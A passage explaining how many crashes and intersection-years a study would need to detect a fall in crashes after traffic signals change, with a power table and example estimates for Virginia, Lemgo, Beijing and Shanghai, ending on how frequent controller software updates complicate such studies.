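The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Without the 0.84, the study would miss a real effect about half the time. For a 10 per cent fall, N is about 1,490 crashes. At five crashes per intersection per year, the study needs about 300 intersection-years of data before the change and 300 after it.

| Fall in crashes | Crashes needed before the change | Intersection-years, before and after together |
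|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 600 |
| 20% | 350 | 140 |
| 30% | 150 | 60 |

The Virginia study supports the figure of 600 intersection-years. Ma and colleagues had 301 intersection-years of data, which gave a standard error of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 10 per cent change would need a standard error of about 3.6 points, and so roughly twice as much data.

The estimate is optimistic, partly because it assumes that nothing else changes between the two periods. Adding an equal number of comparison intersections would account for trends that affect both groups but also add their random variation, so each group would need about 580 intersection-years in each period, or 2,300 in all. If only a quarter of crashes injure anyone, a study of injury crashes would need four times as much data.

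The simpler design would need 300 years of crash records after the change at a single intersection, as in Lemgo. It would need 3.7 years at the 81 intersections in Haidian and Chaoyang, or about seven years with comparison sites. At Shanghai's 360 intersections, it would need ten months, or about 19 months with comparison sites. The Shanghai estimates assume that the city has equally long crash records from before the change and a similar crash rate. A large city could answer the question fairly quickly if it recorded crashes at each signal.

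Software may change during the several years it takes to collect crash data. By December 2024, the Interstate 24 team had released 16 versions of the software that runs its speed limits, including refinements to the learned policy. If a city updated its signals as often, its crash data would combine many versions of the controller, and the average could hide a version that was more dangerous than the rest.
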